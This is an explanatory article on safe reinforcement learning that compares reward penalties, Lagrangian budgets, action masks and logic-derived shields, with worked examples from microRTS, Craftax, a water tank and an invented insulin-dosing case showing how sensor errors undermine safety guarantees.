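# Hard action constraints for safe reinforcement learning, and what they guarantee when sensors are wrong

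## Penalties, hard limits and the sensor between them and the world

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a score after each one, and changes its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, data-centre cooling and, in simulation, insulin dosing. The basic method does not stop the program from trying a dangerous action, either while it learns or afterwards. One remedy is a hard action constraint, a limit that separate software enforces on every action before it takes effect. Some of these limits come with a mathematical proof that the system will stay safe, but the proof starts from a measured state, and the sensor that measures it may be noisy, late or broken.

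### States, actions, rewards and penalties

The state is everything about the system that matters for what happens next, such as a robot's position and speed, or a patient's blood glucose together with the insulin still at work in the body. An action is what the controller does in one time step, and the reward is the number it receives in return. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, which is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, since chance affects most systems. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less.

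The simplest way to add safety is a reward penalty, a number that the designer subtracts from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. The controller can then trade the penalty against other reward. If an unsafe shortcut earns 12 points and the penalty is 10, the controller still gains 2 points by taking it. The controller also learns from a penalty only after the unsafe event has happened, often many times.

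A constrained Markov decision process keeps reward and safety apart. (A Markov decision process is the model just described, with the condition that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Beside the reward R it has a cost C, say 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 for every other step, and a budget d. As Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it, the task is to find the policy that will

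maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d,

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t and E is the average over runs.

Because the budget limits only that average, it permits individual violations. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the version with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Suppose the budget is 0.1, and 99 out of 100 runs have no violations while one run is in the unsafe region for ten steps. The average cost is 0.1, so the policy complies, even if the unsafe region is the foot of a staircase and the robot got there by falling down the stairs.

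The budget does limit the risk in a single run, because the probability of any visit to an unsafe state can never exceed the expected number of visits. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use this inequality in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* to link the two kinds of limit. A budget of 0.1 therefore caps the share of runs with a violation at 10%, though in the staircase example the true share is 1%. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note that a suitable cost function can make a budget imply a limit on the probability of leaving a safe region, but that the two are not equivalent. Discounting weakens the link further, because with γ = 0.99 a violation at step 300 adds about 0.05 to the run's total cost instead of 1.

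In practice, the constrained problem is often turned back into a penalty. A common family of algorithms multiplies the cost by a weight λ, subtracts the result from the reward, and adjusts λ during training to bring the average cost within the budget. The designer no longer has to guess the size of the penalty, but the controller can still trade safety for reward. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) describes these algorithms and the alternatives.

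### Limits on every step

Many real rules must hold every time, not just on average. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface. One mistake is irreversible, and good behavior at other times does not make up for it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives a similar example, a maximum dose at each step of a drug treatment. Wachi and colleagues count seven ways to write a safety constraint. Setting aside near-duplicates leaves five, which differ in what can still go wrong when a policy satisfies them.

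| Limit | Formula (discounting left out) | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ Cₜ] ≤ d | Severe violations in a few runs |
| Chance of any unsafe state | P(some sₜ is unsafe) ≤ δ | Violations of any length in a share δ of runs |
| Expected cost at each step | E[Cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t | A violation at any step, in some runs |
| Total cost, with certainty | P(Σ Cₜ ≤ d) = 1 | Violations in every run, up to the total d |
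| Cost at each step, with certainty | P(Cₜ ≤ w) = 1 for every t | No step above w |

A hard constraint aims at the bottom row by checking each action as it comes, but checking only the immediate result is not enough. A car 20 metres from a wall, moving at 20 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. It hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the fundamental problem of safety-critical control in these terms, as an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which no later action avoids the failure.

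The safe set is therefore defined as a set of states from which some action always keeps the system inside the set. At 30 metres the car is inside it, even though it has not started braking, but at 20 metres it is outside. (*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) instead uses "safe set" for the states that currently break no rule, and "feasible set" for those from which a given policy continues to break none.) If the system starts in the safe set and the check passes only actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the set, the system never leaves it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) proves this by induction up to the end of a run. Its check may reject a safe action, because it overestimates the range of states the action could lead to, but it must never pass an unsafe one.

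Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to enforce a hard constraint on actions. Masking gives forbidden actions probability zero before the controller chooses. Projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Replacement substitutes an action from a fallback controller or one chosen at random from the safe actions. Despite the name, part of the "shield" that Kwon and colleagues place around an insulin policy is not a hard constraint by the definition above. It adds finite bonuses and penalties to the scores of the actions, which usually makes a risky dose unlikely but still possible.

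### How a reading goes wrong

Krasowski and colleagues assume in their proof that the controller observes the full state "with bounded precision", and they exclude systems with hidden states. Whether a real sensor meets that condition depends on how it fails. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) groups sensor faults into faults of value, timing and availability. Six kinds of fault matter most for a safety check, and several of them occur in glucose sensors.

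- Random noise scatters the readings around the true value. Averaging several readings reduces it if their errors are independent. Continuous glucose monitors, worn on the body and read every few minutes, produce a time series instead of independent measurements, as *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* points out, so an error in one reading may well persist into the next.
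- Constant bias moves every reading by the same amount. Averaging leaves it untouched.
- Drift is a bias that grows. According to *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of faults in computer-controlled physical systems, it may go unnoticed until the controller hits its limits or begins to oscillate. In a glucose sensor, drift can produce a steady reading while the patient's glucose is falling, a case that *Continuous glucose monitoring in neonates* singles out.
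- Delay means that the reading describes an earlier state. Glucose monitors measure the fluid between cells, which lags behind the blood by roughly 8 to 10 minutes in steady conditions; *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring* cites reports of up to 45.
- Missing data leave the check with no current reading. The gap is at least visible.
- A stuck value repeats the same number, and each repetition looks plausible. Windmann and colleagues class it with missing data, since numbers keep arriving but information does not. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on faults in smart-home devices, draws the line elsewhere: between sensors that shut down and sensors that stay on and deliver wrong data.

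One device can combine several of these errors. *Development of an Error Model for a Factory-Calibrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensor* (Vettoretti, Battocchio and colleagues, 2019) used 79 recordings from one commercial glucose sensor to split its error into the lag between blood and tissue, calibration error, and random noise.

The size of an error is also a poor measure of its danger. Torimoto and Okada (2026), in *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems*, compare two readings on a standard chart of clinical risk. A reading of 400 mg/dL when the true value is 310 falls in the harmless zone because the treatment would be the same, but a reading of 80 when the true value is 65 falls in a dangerous zone because it hides low glucose. The direction of the error also matters for an insulin controller, because readings above the true value lead to too much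 insulin and then to low glucose.

### When the conditions change

A guarantee can still hold with a noisy sensor if the designer allowed for that amount of noise, but it may fail if the noise increases after the design is finished. Such an increase is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions under which a controller or check was built and those in which it runs. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five possible sources of shift: the starting state, the sensor, the execution of the policy (on different hardware, for instance), the dynamics of the system, and the reward.

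A shift in the system means that the same action in the same state now has a different effect, as when a new patient responds more strongly to a drug. A shift in the sensor means that the same state now produces different readings, and it can be hard to detect from the readings alone. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, a robot starts on the left in 70% of runs and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left in only 30% of runs, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera still shows "left" in 70% of runs, but every reading is now wrong. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for comparison tests a shift in the sensor. Their selection doesn't cover the whole field, but it suggests that there is little evidence that general claims of robustness hold for this kind of shift.

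The states the agent visits can also change. Wibowo and colleagues treat this as an effect of further learning or of a change in one of the five sources, which is the right view for finding the cause. The cause hardly matters for a check that learned its model or its error estimate from data, because the check now works in states where it has few examples.

### Four questions for any guarantee

1. What is the promise? It may concern an average cost, the chance of a violation, or every single step. It may also concern only the next state, with nothing about the state after that.

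2. Over what time does it hold? Some methods promise safety only once training has finished, others during training as well. The number of steps matters just as much. Suppose a check is right with probability 99.9% at each step and runs every five minutes, which makes 288 steps a day. If the failures are independent, it gets through a whole day without one only about 75% of the time.

3. With what probability? *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) offers safety with high probability only, because of sensor noise, disturbances and uncertainty in the learned model of the system. There can be two probabilities at once. The method of Mestres and colleagues can train a policy to stay in a safe region in, say, 95% of runs, but the proof that training respects this target, up to a margin for estimation error, is itself only probable,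 and its probability falls with every further update of the policy.

4. Under which assumptions? When Zhao and colleagues list the guarantees of published methods, they set the assumptions alongside, among them fully known dynamics and a perfectly learned model. Krasowski and colleagues need a model whose predictions include everything that the real system can do. Any claim about a physical system also needs an error bound, the largest difference between measured and true state that the proof tolerates.

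Question 4 is where sensors come in, and a guarantee with a flawless answer to the other three can fail on it.

### A dose from a wrong reading

In this example with invented numbers, one unit of a drug lowers a blood level by 50, and the level must not fall below 70. If the sensor shows 130, a hard limit based on that reading allows up to (130 − 70) / 50 = 1.2 units.

Suppose the true level is 110. The dose of 1.2 units lowers it by 60, to 50, which is well below the limit. The check calculated correctly and applied its rule to every action. It would have allowed the same dose from any controller, learned or not.

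Suppose the designer assumes that the sensor is never off by more than 20 and subtracts that bound from the reading first. The limit becomes (130 − 20 − 70) / 50 = 0.8 units. If the true level is 110, the maximum dose lowers it by 40, to exactly 70. If the reading was right, the level ends at 90, and if the true level was 150, it ends at 110. In both cases, the margin gives the patient less of the drug than would have been safe. At any reading of 90 or below, the check allows no drug at all.

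The corrected rule guarantees that the level will not fall below 70 after one dose if the sensor error is at most 20 and one unit lowers the level by no more than 50, but either condition can fail.

If the patient is more sensitive and one unit lowers the level by 75, then 0.8 units take a true 110 down to 50, the same result as with no margin. A bound on sensor error does not protect against a shift in the system, which needs a separate bound. Dividing by 75 instead of 50 allows about 0.53 units, and the level again ends at 70.

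If the sensor is stuck at 130, the first dose may do no harm. When the true level is also 130, the reading is correct and the dose lowers the level to 90. The sensor still reads 130, which is now 40 too high, so the check allows another 0.8 units and the level falls to 50.

If the level falls by 2 a minute, a ten-minute delay makes the reading 20 too high. That uses up the whole bound and leaves no room for noise or bias.

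The drug may also be slow to act. If the controller requests a second dose before the first takes effect, the reading has not changed, and the check again allows 0.8 units. Together, the two doses lower a true level of 110 to 30, even though the sensor stays within its error bound. The check fails because the state omits the drug already given. As with the car in front of the wall, the current level looks acceptable although a fall is already on its way. Subtracting the first dose's remaining effect of 40 changes the second calculation to (130 − 20 − 40 − 70) / 50 = 0, so the check allows no second dose.

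The usual accuracy statistics for glucose monitors do not supply the example's error bound of 20 mg/dL. The common summary is an average relative error, and *Beyond Mean Absolute Relative Difference (MARD)*, a critical editorial, objects that this number omits the timing, direction and clinical consequences of errors. Torimoto and Okada report that, for monitors that people may dose from, American approval criteria require at least 70% of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL to be within 15% of the reference value. At a true 130 mg/dL, 15% is 19.5 mg/dL, almost exactly the bound in the example, but up to 30% of readings in that range can be off by more than 15% without breaching the criterion.

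## A strategy game: masking illegal moves or penalising them

In a computer game, a check on actions can read the exact state from the game's memory, so sensor error does not affect it. Games therefore allow a clean comparison between a mask, which removes forbidden actions, and a penalty, which only discourages them. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compares the two in microRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent commanded a base and a worker, and earned 1 point each time the worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to the base. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps.

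The agent gives an order by filling in eight fields, including the square of the unit to command, the type of action, a direction and the square to attack. A map of h × w squares allows 9,216(hw)² combinations, about 2.4 million on a 4×4 map and 3.1 billion on a 24×24 map, and most of them are invalid. Usually only the base and the worker can take orders, so a randomly chosen square holds a unit that can take orders 12.5% of the time on the 4×4 map and about 0.35% of the time on the 24×24 map. The game discards invalid orders, and the agent loses only a step, so the experiment is mainly about learning and its lessons for safety are indirect.

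### From scores to probabilities

A policy network gives every action a score, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(score of a) / sum of exp(score) over all actions.

A higher score means a higher probability, but no finite score gives a probability of exactly zero. A mask therefore replaces the score of each forbidden action with minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so forbidden actions get zero probability, and the probabilities of the remaining actions sum to 1 in the same proportions as before.

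Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is forbidden. Masking sets the first probability to 0 and divides the other two by their sum, 0.5, which gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

Subtracting 5 from the forbidden action's score, instead of masking the action, makes it unlikely but still possible. The action's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0034, and its new probability is 0.0034 / 0.5034, or about 0.7%. Over 100 such decisions, the agent has a 49% chance of taking the forbidden action at least once. Further training can also cancel the penalty by raising the network's own score for that action by 5. A finite penalty on scores is therefore not a hard constraint, and the insulin "shield" of Kwon and colleagues, mentioned earlier, has this problem.

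In practice, Huang and Ontañón replace a forbidden action's score with −100,000,000 instead of minus infinity. The exponential of that number is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and the network cannot raise the score because the mask overwrites whatever the network produced. If the mask forbids every action, however, all the scores are equal, and the softmax spreads the probability evenly over the forbidden actions. With true minus infinity, the program would divide zero by zero. The designer therefore needs a separate rule for states in which the check allows no action.

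### Why the policy gradient stays valid

Policy-gradient methods train the network by sampling actions and then changing its parameters θ in the direction

G · ∇ log π(a | s),

where G is the discounted reward that followed the action and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. On average, this direction increases the expected return, provided that π is differentiable and that the sampled actions really come from π. The mask sits outside the network, so it isn't obvious that either condition survives.

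Huang and Ontañón prove that the policy gradient can still be computed correctly when illegal moves are masked. In any given state, the mask either leaves a move's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the network and the mask together form a single differentiable policy π′. The agent samples from π′, so the usual formula gives the correct gradient when π′ replaces π.

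For a softmax policy, the derivative of log π(a) with respect to the chosen action's score is 1 − π(a). With respect to any other action's score, it is minus that action's probability. If the agent picks the second of the three actions above and G is 1, the update without a mask is (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2). With the mask it is (0, +0.4, −0.4), so the forbidden action's score does not change.

Some programs sample actions with the mask but compute the update without it, so the gradient is for a different policy from the one that chose the actions. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking. Agents trained this way did well on small maps, and on the 4×4 map they learned to cross to the far side for extra resources. On the 24×24 map they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, against 18% with proper masking, and their policies changed far more from one update to the next. *Gym-μRTS* (2021)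 later found proper masking clearly better in the full game.

The proof shows only that training searches correctly among the policies the mask allows, even if the mask forbids the wrong actions.

### The results in microRTS

Huang and Ontañón trained every agent for 500,000 steps with proximal policy optimization, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and repeated each run with four random seeds. The penalised agents lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid order. The masked agents could select only valid units and valid attack targets. The mask did not cover an order's other fields, so these agents could still tell a worker to harvest in a direction where there were no resources.

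The table shows the average return over the last ten episodes. A return of 40 counts as solving the task.

| Map | Penalty 1 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.01 | No penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 33.53 |
| 10×10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40 | 25.93 |
| 16×16 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 17.32 |
| 24×24 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.37 |

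Masked agents found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map. They solved the task after 9% of the training time on the smallest map and 18% on the largest. (The paper's text gives roughly 12% for all maps, which flatters the largest.)

The penalties stopped most invalid orders. On the 10×10 map, agents with any penalty above zero almost never selected an invalid unit by the end, while agents without a penalty did so about 90 times per episode. But the penalised agents hardly harvested anything either. With a penalty of 1, the agents failed even on the 4×4 map, where a penalty of 0.01 worked perfectly. Huang and Ontañón attribute this to the large penalty discouraging exploration.

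### How invalid actions damage valid ones

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer a more specific explanation. In a dungeon game, for example, "descend" might work only on a staircase. Early in training the agent wanders through corridors, where "descend" achieves nothing, and each update lowers the action's score there. The network uses the same parameters for all states, so the score also falls on staircases the agent has never reached. When the agent reaches one, it hardly ever tries the only action that helps. This can happen without an explicit penalty, because a wasted step is already worse than a useful one.

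Their theorem puts a bound on the damage. If there are n actions, all equally likely at the start, the probability of the suppressed action in the unvisited state is at most

e⁻ᴷ / n,

where K adds up all the downward pushes that have carried over from visited states. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 2.3%, and K = 5 brings the bound down to 0.016%. The proof assumes that the scores are linear in a fixed set of features, that the invalid action is always worse than the best valid one by some margin, and that the unvisited state shares features with the visited ones. Deep networks do not keep their features fixed, but Zabounidis and colleagues measured a substantial overlap in them.

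They also observed the effect directly in Craftax, a game with 43 actions. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" on a staircase fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed between roughly 50% and 100%. A standard remedy, rewarding the policy for keeping its choices random, limits how far the probability falls but does not remove the suppression.

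The unmasked agents did eventually recover, though. With the largest network, they ended with a return of 43.9, against 45.6 for masked agents, a far smaller gap than in microRTS. Huang and Ontañón stopped training after 500,000 steps, so part of the gap they found may be due to short training. There is strong evidence that masking speeds up learning, but much less evidence that penalties can never work.

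### What a reward penalty permits

Even when learning succeeds, the controller still trades penalties against rewards. Suppose a risky action earns 1 point and fails 2% of the time, while a safe action earns 0.7 points. With a penalty p for each failure, the risky action is worth 1 − 0.02p on average, which is more than 0.7 for any p below 15. With a penalty of 10, a perfectly trained controller takes the risky action every time and fails in 2% of its decisions.

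The designer can set p to 20, but choosing a large enough penalty requires knowing the failure rate. If the true rate is 1%, the break-even penalty rises to 30, and the controller goes back to the risky action. Even with a failure rate of 2%, there is a 36% chance that 50 attempts produce no failure, in which case the controller never receives the penalty and learns nothing from it, however large it is.

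Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, train language models to play chess with the allowed moves listed in the prompt. A move outside the list ends the attempt and incurs a fixed penalty. If that penalty is finite, the list is a soft constraint. They note that as the penalty goes to infinity, the optimal policy gives zero probability to every move outside the list, as a hard mask would. This holds only for the optimal policy. A model in training can still name a forbidden move, whereas a mask on the scores prevents this from the first step.

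### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method is the approach mentioned earlier that adjusts the penalty weight λ during training. It turns the constrained problem with budget d into

maximise over policies, minimise over λ ≥ 0: E[reward] − λ(E[cost] − d).

As the policy trains, the program measures the average cost and updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average cost − d)),

where η is a small step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a price that the program learns. The price goes up while the policy is over budget and can come down once the policy is safely below it.

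Suppose the constraint in the example above counts failures and allows one per 100 decisions. At λ = 0 the policy always takes the risky action and fails 2% of the time, so λ rises. Once λ passes 15, the policy switches to the safe action, failures stop, and λ falls. It hovers around 15, the break-even point that the designer would otherwise have to work out by hand.

The best policy within this budget takes the risky action half the time and earns 0.85 on average. It fails in 1% of decisions, which meets the budget exactly, but each risky action still has a 2% chance of failure. A budget of zero would eventually eliminate the risky action, but only after enough failures to raise λ above 15.

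The example also shows why λ tends to swing. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the update of λ to integral control, in which a controller reacts to accumulated past error. Such a controller responds late and then overshoots, and the agent breaks the constraint during training each time λ is too low. The paper adds one term that reacts to the present error and another that reacts to its rate of change, as an ordinary industrial controller does.

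Six years later, researchers are still trying to reduce these oscillations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a separate penalty weight for each state, which comes closer to enforcing a limit at every step. Using a network to supply these weights can wrongly raise the penalty in safe states near a hazard, and it worsens the oscillation, so the method adds a quadratic penalty that responds immediately. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the usual weight update with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances. Its experiments are all in simulation.

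Even with steadier weights, the method still controls only the average cost. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the cost per episode during training on a simulated driving task. The plain algorithm, with no safety term, had an average cost of 19.9, and the worst 1% of episodes had costs of 68 or more. With the update of Stooke and colleagues, the average fell to 13.7, but the worst 1% had costs of 83 or more. The comparison covers one task and comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, so it is weak evidence that the update makes bad episodes worse. It does show that the average can improve while the worst episodes do not. The average also depends on the training conditions, and a policy that meets its budget on some patients may exceed it on others.

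### What the mask costs

A mask avoids these trade-offs, but the policy never learns the limit because the update for a forbidden action is zero. When Huang and Ontañón switched the mask off after training, the agents selected an invalid unit about 64 times per episode on the 4×4 map, and about 165 times in at most 200 steps on the 16×16 map. They still gathered a fair amount, as the last column of the table shows. Huang and Ontañón call this significantly better than the penalised agents, which is true on the three larger maps, but on the smallest map the agents with a penalty of 0.01 did better.

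Zabounidis and colleagues found that, without the true mask, the return of their masked agents fell from 45.6 to −0.9 in Craftax and from 1.0 to 0.3 in a simple corridor task. The network represented states where an action was valid and states where it was invalid almost identically, with a correlation of 0.8 or more. It had not learned to distinguish them because the mask had always done so.

Dependence on the mask causes trouble even in routine testing. According to the documentation of Stable-Baselines3 Contrib, a widely used software library, users must evaluate masked policies with special functions that supply the mask. The same page lists continuous actions, such as the torque of a motor, as unsupported. These actions have no finite list of scores to overwrite, so safety filters use projection or replacement instead.

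For a safety limit, depending on the mask is tolerable as long as the mask runs whenever the controller does. But the dependence makes the mask a single point of failure, because nothing in the policy prevents an unsafe action if the mask's input is wrong.

One response is to teach the network some of the constraints. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) do this in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, which assigns jobs to factory machines that can break down. They keep an external mask for breakdowns, which no policy could predict, and train the network to lower the scores of actions that break the shop's fixed rules.

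Zabounidis and colleagues instead train the network to predict which actions are valid, using the true mask as training labels, and use the prediction when the true mask is unavailable. In Craftax this gave a return of 43.2, close to the unmasked agents' 43.9, with predictions that were 99% accurate. If that accuracy holds across all 43 actions, the predicted mask makes about four errors per ten states on average. Their training method also gives most weight to errors that would change the policy's behaviour. This makes sense for improving the return, but it gives little weight to errors about catastrophic actions that the policy rarely considers.

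A mask needs accurate information about the state, which outside a game may have to come from a camera. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a mask that relies on a network's estimate of the state, using puzzles such as Sudoku. The network estimates facts about the board ("this square holds a 1"), and exact logical rules then decide which moves to allow. Across 16 tasks, between 0.1% and 6.1% of training episodes contained a forbidden move, compared with at least 99.9% for a Lagrangian method in 14 of the same tasks. The learned mask is still not a hard guarantee, because even correct rules can allow a forbidden move when the network misreads a digit. On the smallest Sudoku board, 0.1% of episodes contained a violation when the program received the numbers and 6.1% when it received images of handwritten digits, although larger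 boards showed no consistent gap.

The mask can also take a lot of computation. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of designing a building, where each action refines the plan. Checking whether a refinement meets the project's constraints may take extensive simulation, and nobody can check every possible design in advance. Designers of such systems usually penalise invalid actions instead, and Reboul and colleagues attribute the poor results to mixing two kinds of signal. Whether an action is allowed is fixed, so one attempt can settle it, while a reward is noisy and needs many samples.

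They study how an agent can learn the mask by trying actions. In their model, an action is valid if a weighted sum of d known features is positive, and each attempt reveals that sum exactly. An agent that never repeats a known mistake makes at most d invalid attempts, because each one supplies a new equation for the d unknown weights. In the worst case, any algorithm's lost reward also grows in proportion to d. With 16 features, up to 16 episodes may end in an invalid action before the agent learns the mask.

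Those attempts do little harm in software, but on a machine each one could be a crash, and a noisy sensor would not give the sum exactly. So before the first attempt, the designer has to work out the forbidden actions from a model of how the machine behaves.

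## A water tank: computing a shield from a written safety rule

Working out by hand which actions a machine must avoid takes a lot of work, and mistakes are easy to miss. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) automate this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The designer writes a safety rule in a formal language and supplies a rough model of the machine, and an algorithm uses both to compute a shield, a component that lists the allowed actions in each state.

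"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Every second, a learned controller decides whether the inflow valve should be open or closed. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and the outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. The energy needed to keep the water warm depends on the water level, and the controller has to learn how by trial and error. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each new valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear.

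### Turning the rule into a game

The formal language is linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. The tank needs only two of its symbols: G means "at every step from now on", and X means "at the next step". The rule is

G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)

and G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))

and G((close and X open) → (XX open and XXX open)).

The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. The method accepts only safety rules, which are rules whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps, as an overflow does. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety rule, because a drone that hasn't arrived yet may still arrive later.

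The model leaves out energy use and probabilities. It includes only the possible changes in water level, and it must cover everything the real tank can do. The algorithm combines the rule and the model into one system, whose states record the water level and recent valve settings. For the 100-litre tank, this system has 602 states.

The algorithm then treats control as a game between two players. The controller picks the valve setting, and the environment picks any inflow and outflow that the model permits. The controller loses if the rule is ever broken. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case without requiring probability estimates.

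The states from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does, form the winning region. It is the largest possible safe set in the sense used earlier. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to find it by working backwards:

1. Start with the set of states that break the rule.
2. Add every state in which each available action could lead into the set.
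3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing. The remaining states are the winning region.

The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region. In the 100-litre tank, it forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add up to 6 litres, so opening it at 93 litres leads to 99 at most, while opening it at 94 could lead to 100. Closing the valve is safe at 4 litres or more, because three seconds of outflow remove at most 3 litres.

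In *Pure-Past Action Masking*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues write such limits directly as rules for each action, without solving the game. Checking these rules takes time proportional to their length, whereas computing a shield can take time doubly exponential in the length of the safety rule. For the tank, the rules allow "open" only at 93 litres or below and "close" only at 4 litres or above, and they allow a change of setting only after three seconds in the current one.

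But these rules have to be written correctly. Suppose, as in the original example, that "open" also covers keeping an open valve open. If the valve opens at 93 litres and the level rises to 95, the first rule forbids "open" because the level is above 93, and the second forbids "close" because the valve has only just opened. The controller is then in a stuck state, with no allowed action. Varricchione and colleagues assume that some action is always available, whereas solving the game proves it, because the winning region excludes any state where every action is dangerous.

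### The algorithm on a small tank

A tank with levels 0 to 4 is small enough to solve by hand. Levels 0 and 4 are forbidden, an open valve adds 1 or 2 levels per step, and a closed one removes 0 or 1. The valve can switch between open and closed at every step.

| Level | After "open" | After "closed" | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | open |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | closed |
| 3 | 4 or overflow | 2 or 3 | closed |

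The algorithm starts with the forbidden levels 0 and 4. Each of the other levels has an action that cannot lead to 0 or 4, so step 2 adds no forbidden levels and the winning region is 1, 2 and 3. The shield allows exactly one action at each level, so the agent has nothing left to learn.

Now suppose that an open valve can also add 3. At level 1, "open" might lead to 4 and "closed" to 0, so the first pass adds level 1 to the dangerous set. The second pass adds level 2, because "closed" might lead from there to 1, and the third adds level 3, because "closed" might lead from there to 2. This small change to the model empties the winning region, so no shield exists, even though the next step from levels 2 and 3 could still have been safe. Könighofer and colleagues recommend relaxing the safety requirement in such cases, if possible.

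### Before or after the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues propose two places for the shield. The first is before the controller, where a preemptive shield provides a list of safe actions at each step. This list is an action mask computed from the rule and the model, and it is easy to add to learning algorithms that have a masked version, such as proximal policy optimization.

A post-posed shield sits after the controller and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. It works with any controller, even one that has finished learning and receives no information about the shield. The controller can also submit a ranked list of actions. The shield then carries out the first safe action on the list and substitutes another action only if all of them are unsafe.

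Replacing an action complicates learning. Suppose the controller selects "open" and the shield closes the valve instead. The controller records the resulting reward for "close", but it also needs a reward to record for "open". One option is a penalty, which trains the controller not to select "open" again. The other is to record the same reward for both actions, in which case the controller may keep selecting "open", since the result is just as good. The shield has to stay on after training in both cases, because even the penalty does not guarantee that the final policy avoids selecting unsafe actions.

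An algorithm that converges without a shield also converges with one, provided that the shield always replaces actions in the same way (or with the same probabilities). The proof also assumes that the learner can see the shield's internal state. In the 100-litre tank, for example, the learner cannot tell from the water level alone whether the valve has been open long enough to be closed.

### The experiments

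Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulation on five tasks. Computing a shield took 2 seconds or less in every case for which they report a time.

- On a 9×9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or standing on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. With the shield it broke neither rule and learned faster. Without the shield, and with a large penalty for unsafe actions, it never reached the maximum reward.
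- On a 15×9 grid, the robot had to avoid a moving opponent. Of the versions tested, only the one with a post-posed shield, three ranked actions and no penalty found the best path.
- A simulated car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall. It never crashed with the shield, but without it the car was still crashing at the end of training.
- In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and was not allowed to surface early without having rescued a diver. The shield prevented all violations and left the score unchanged.
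- In the 100-litre tank, two standard learning algorithms found the best policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it.

In Seaquest, the controller received only images of the screen, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers from the simulator's memory. Reading these values directly made the rule enforceable, but the experiment therefore does not test a shield that has to rely on the images.

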